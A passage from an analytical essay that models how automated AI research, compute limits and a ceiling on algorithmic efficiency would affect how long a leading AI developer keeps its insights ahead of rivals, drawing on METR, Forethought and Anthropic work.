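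METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, according to Lorica. That counts against the more pessimistic estimate, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

#### What the limit means for rivals

If experiments hold everyone back, the tenfold speed-ups in the earlier table won't happen, and secrets will last about as long as they do now. Automated researchers would still help by choosing better experiments. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, human AI researchers suggested that automated researchers could catch subtle bugs, stop hopeless runs early and make every experiment as informative as today's best ones. Some thought the effect would be small, while others thought it could be very significant.

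They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because writing the code is most of the work in a small experiment. In the earlier mixture of nine easy insights and three hard ones a year, suppose that the easy ones need only small experiments and that research on them runs ten times faster for everyone, while research on the hard ones doesn't speed up. An easy secret would then last two weeks instead of nearly five months, and a hard one would still last five years. Nearly every new secret would be lost within weeks, but the leader would still hold about 3.5 easy secrets and 15 hard ones at a time, because it would also find easy ones ten times as fast.

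Differences in compute would also matter more once research is automated. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips can still hire equally good people, and under Greenblatt's formula it makes progress 2.8 (10^0.45) times more slowly than the leader. But automated researchers run on chips too, so once they do the work, the company would have a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the experiments, and would be ten times slower. In the simple model, the leader would go from about 17 exclusive insights to 60.

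This seems the strongest reason to expect longer lags for companies that are short of chips. Tenfold gaps in compute already exist, for instance between Anthropic and MiniMax. It is a much weaker reason to expect longer lags among companies with similar compute. Superintelligent research could therefore shorten the time one large American developer needs to rediscover another's insights, while lengthening the time a smaller Chinese one needs.

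#### Would progress keep accelerating?

An explosion also requires that better software produce further improvements faster than those improvements get harder to find. Forethought tested this by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. It used the estimate that the compute needed to train language models halves every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. Forethought estimated that efficiency doubles every six months.

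Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. If efficiency has been doubling every six months, this requires research effort to have grown less than fourfold a year. Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers, found that it had probably grown more slowly than that, and concluded that an intelligence explosion is plausible.

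The answer can change if experiments count as effort. If, in round figures, the number of researchers doubled every year and experiment compute grew fivefold, Greenblatt's formula would give a threefold rise in effort each year, or about 1.6 doublings, for two doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of effort would then yield 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which is enough for an explosion if both inputs keep growing. But in a software intelligence explosion the hardware is fixed, and only labour grows. Each doubling of labour then adds 0.55 doublings of effort, which yield 0.69 doublings of efficiency, so progress slows down.

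Forethought accepts that limited compute would slow progress but thinks there are plausible ways around the limit. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's version with large experiments does not include this gain. If better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, an experiment near the frontier takes as big a share of the chips as before. Which view is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and the answer probably differs from one insight to another.

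If progress accelerates, a one-month lead gives the leader a larger advantage every month, as in the example of the two developers. If progress slows, the rival's gap in efficiency shrinks even though it stays a month behind, because the leader gains less each month.

### What happens when ideas run out?

The simple model assumes there are always more insights to find. But algorithms must have some limit to their efficiency, and fast research would reach it sooner.

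Suppose 100 insights remain, the leader finds each at a rate of 2 a year, and a follower working alone finds each at half that rate.

| Time | Leader has found | Follower has found | Leader is ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63 | 39 | 24 |
| 8 months | 74 | 49 | 25 |
| 1 year | 86 | 63 | 23 |
| 2 years | 98 | 86 | 12 |
| 4 years | 100 | 98 | 2 |

The leader always works twice as fast as its rival, but its lead peaks after eight months and then shrinks because it has run out of things to find. If both worked ten times faster, the lead would peak after 25 days and almost disappear within five months. If algorithms can only improve so much, even a leader that is always faster can't keep its advantage in them.

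Nobody knows how much further AI algorithms can improve. Mowshowitz summarises METR as seeing no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic so far. Forethought cites a study of algorithms of all kinds, in which nearly half of the families became basically no more efficient on large problems over several decades. Some of those may already be near their limit. For example, computer scientists have proved that no method of sorting a list by comparing its items can do much better than one from the 1940s. Neural network training is much less well understood, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model reads, so training may still have a lot of room to improve.

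Once every company had nearly the best possible algorithms, a lead would consist of chips, data, energy and money, and it might last longer. At present growth rates, a rival with all the leader's insights but a tenth of its compute is about 10 months behind. If algorithms stopped improving, the rival could match the leader's results only by adding compute, and it would be about 17 months behind.

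A ceiling would therefore help a follower only if the competition was still open when the follower reached it. In the example with tenfold speed, the leader has better algorithms for about five months. It could use that lead to make money and order chips, or to do something more drastic. The follower would then catch up on algorithms but still be behind in other ways.

### Observations that would favour each side

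| What to watch | Points to shorter lags | Points to longer lags |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed at several companies | Similar speed-ups at about the same time | One company speeds up much more than the rest |
| The followers' models | Stay the same number of months behind, or fewer, as research accelerates | Fall further behind, especially the leaders' internal models |
| Duplicate results from different companies' AI systems | Continue after the backlog of well-known problems shrinks | Become rare |
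| Rerunning a search with a model from before the discovery | The model often finds the insight | The model seldom finds it |
| Small experiments | Predict what works at large scale | Keep missing methods that work only at large scale |
| Chips | Followers' share of computing power grows | The leader's share grows |

A stable gap in months could be misleading, because if research ran ten times faster, followers six months behind would be missing ten times as much research as they are now.

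The most useful thing to know is how fast different companies do research, because the ratio between their speeds determines how many secrets a leader can hold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their compute. Outsiders could roughly compare research speeds if they had the first and third measurements from every leading developer. Anthropic has published its own figures and says it will give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

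Published figures might come too late to help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. At the speeds in the table of equal and unequal research, a rival with the same tools could have rediscovered most of the leader's July secrets several times over by then.
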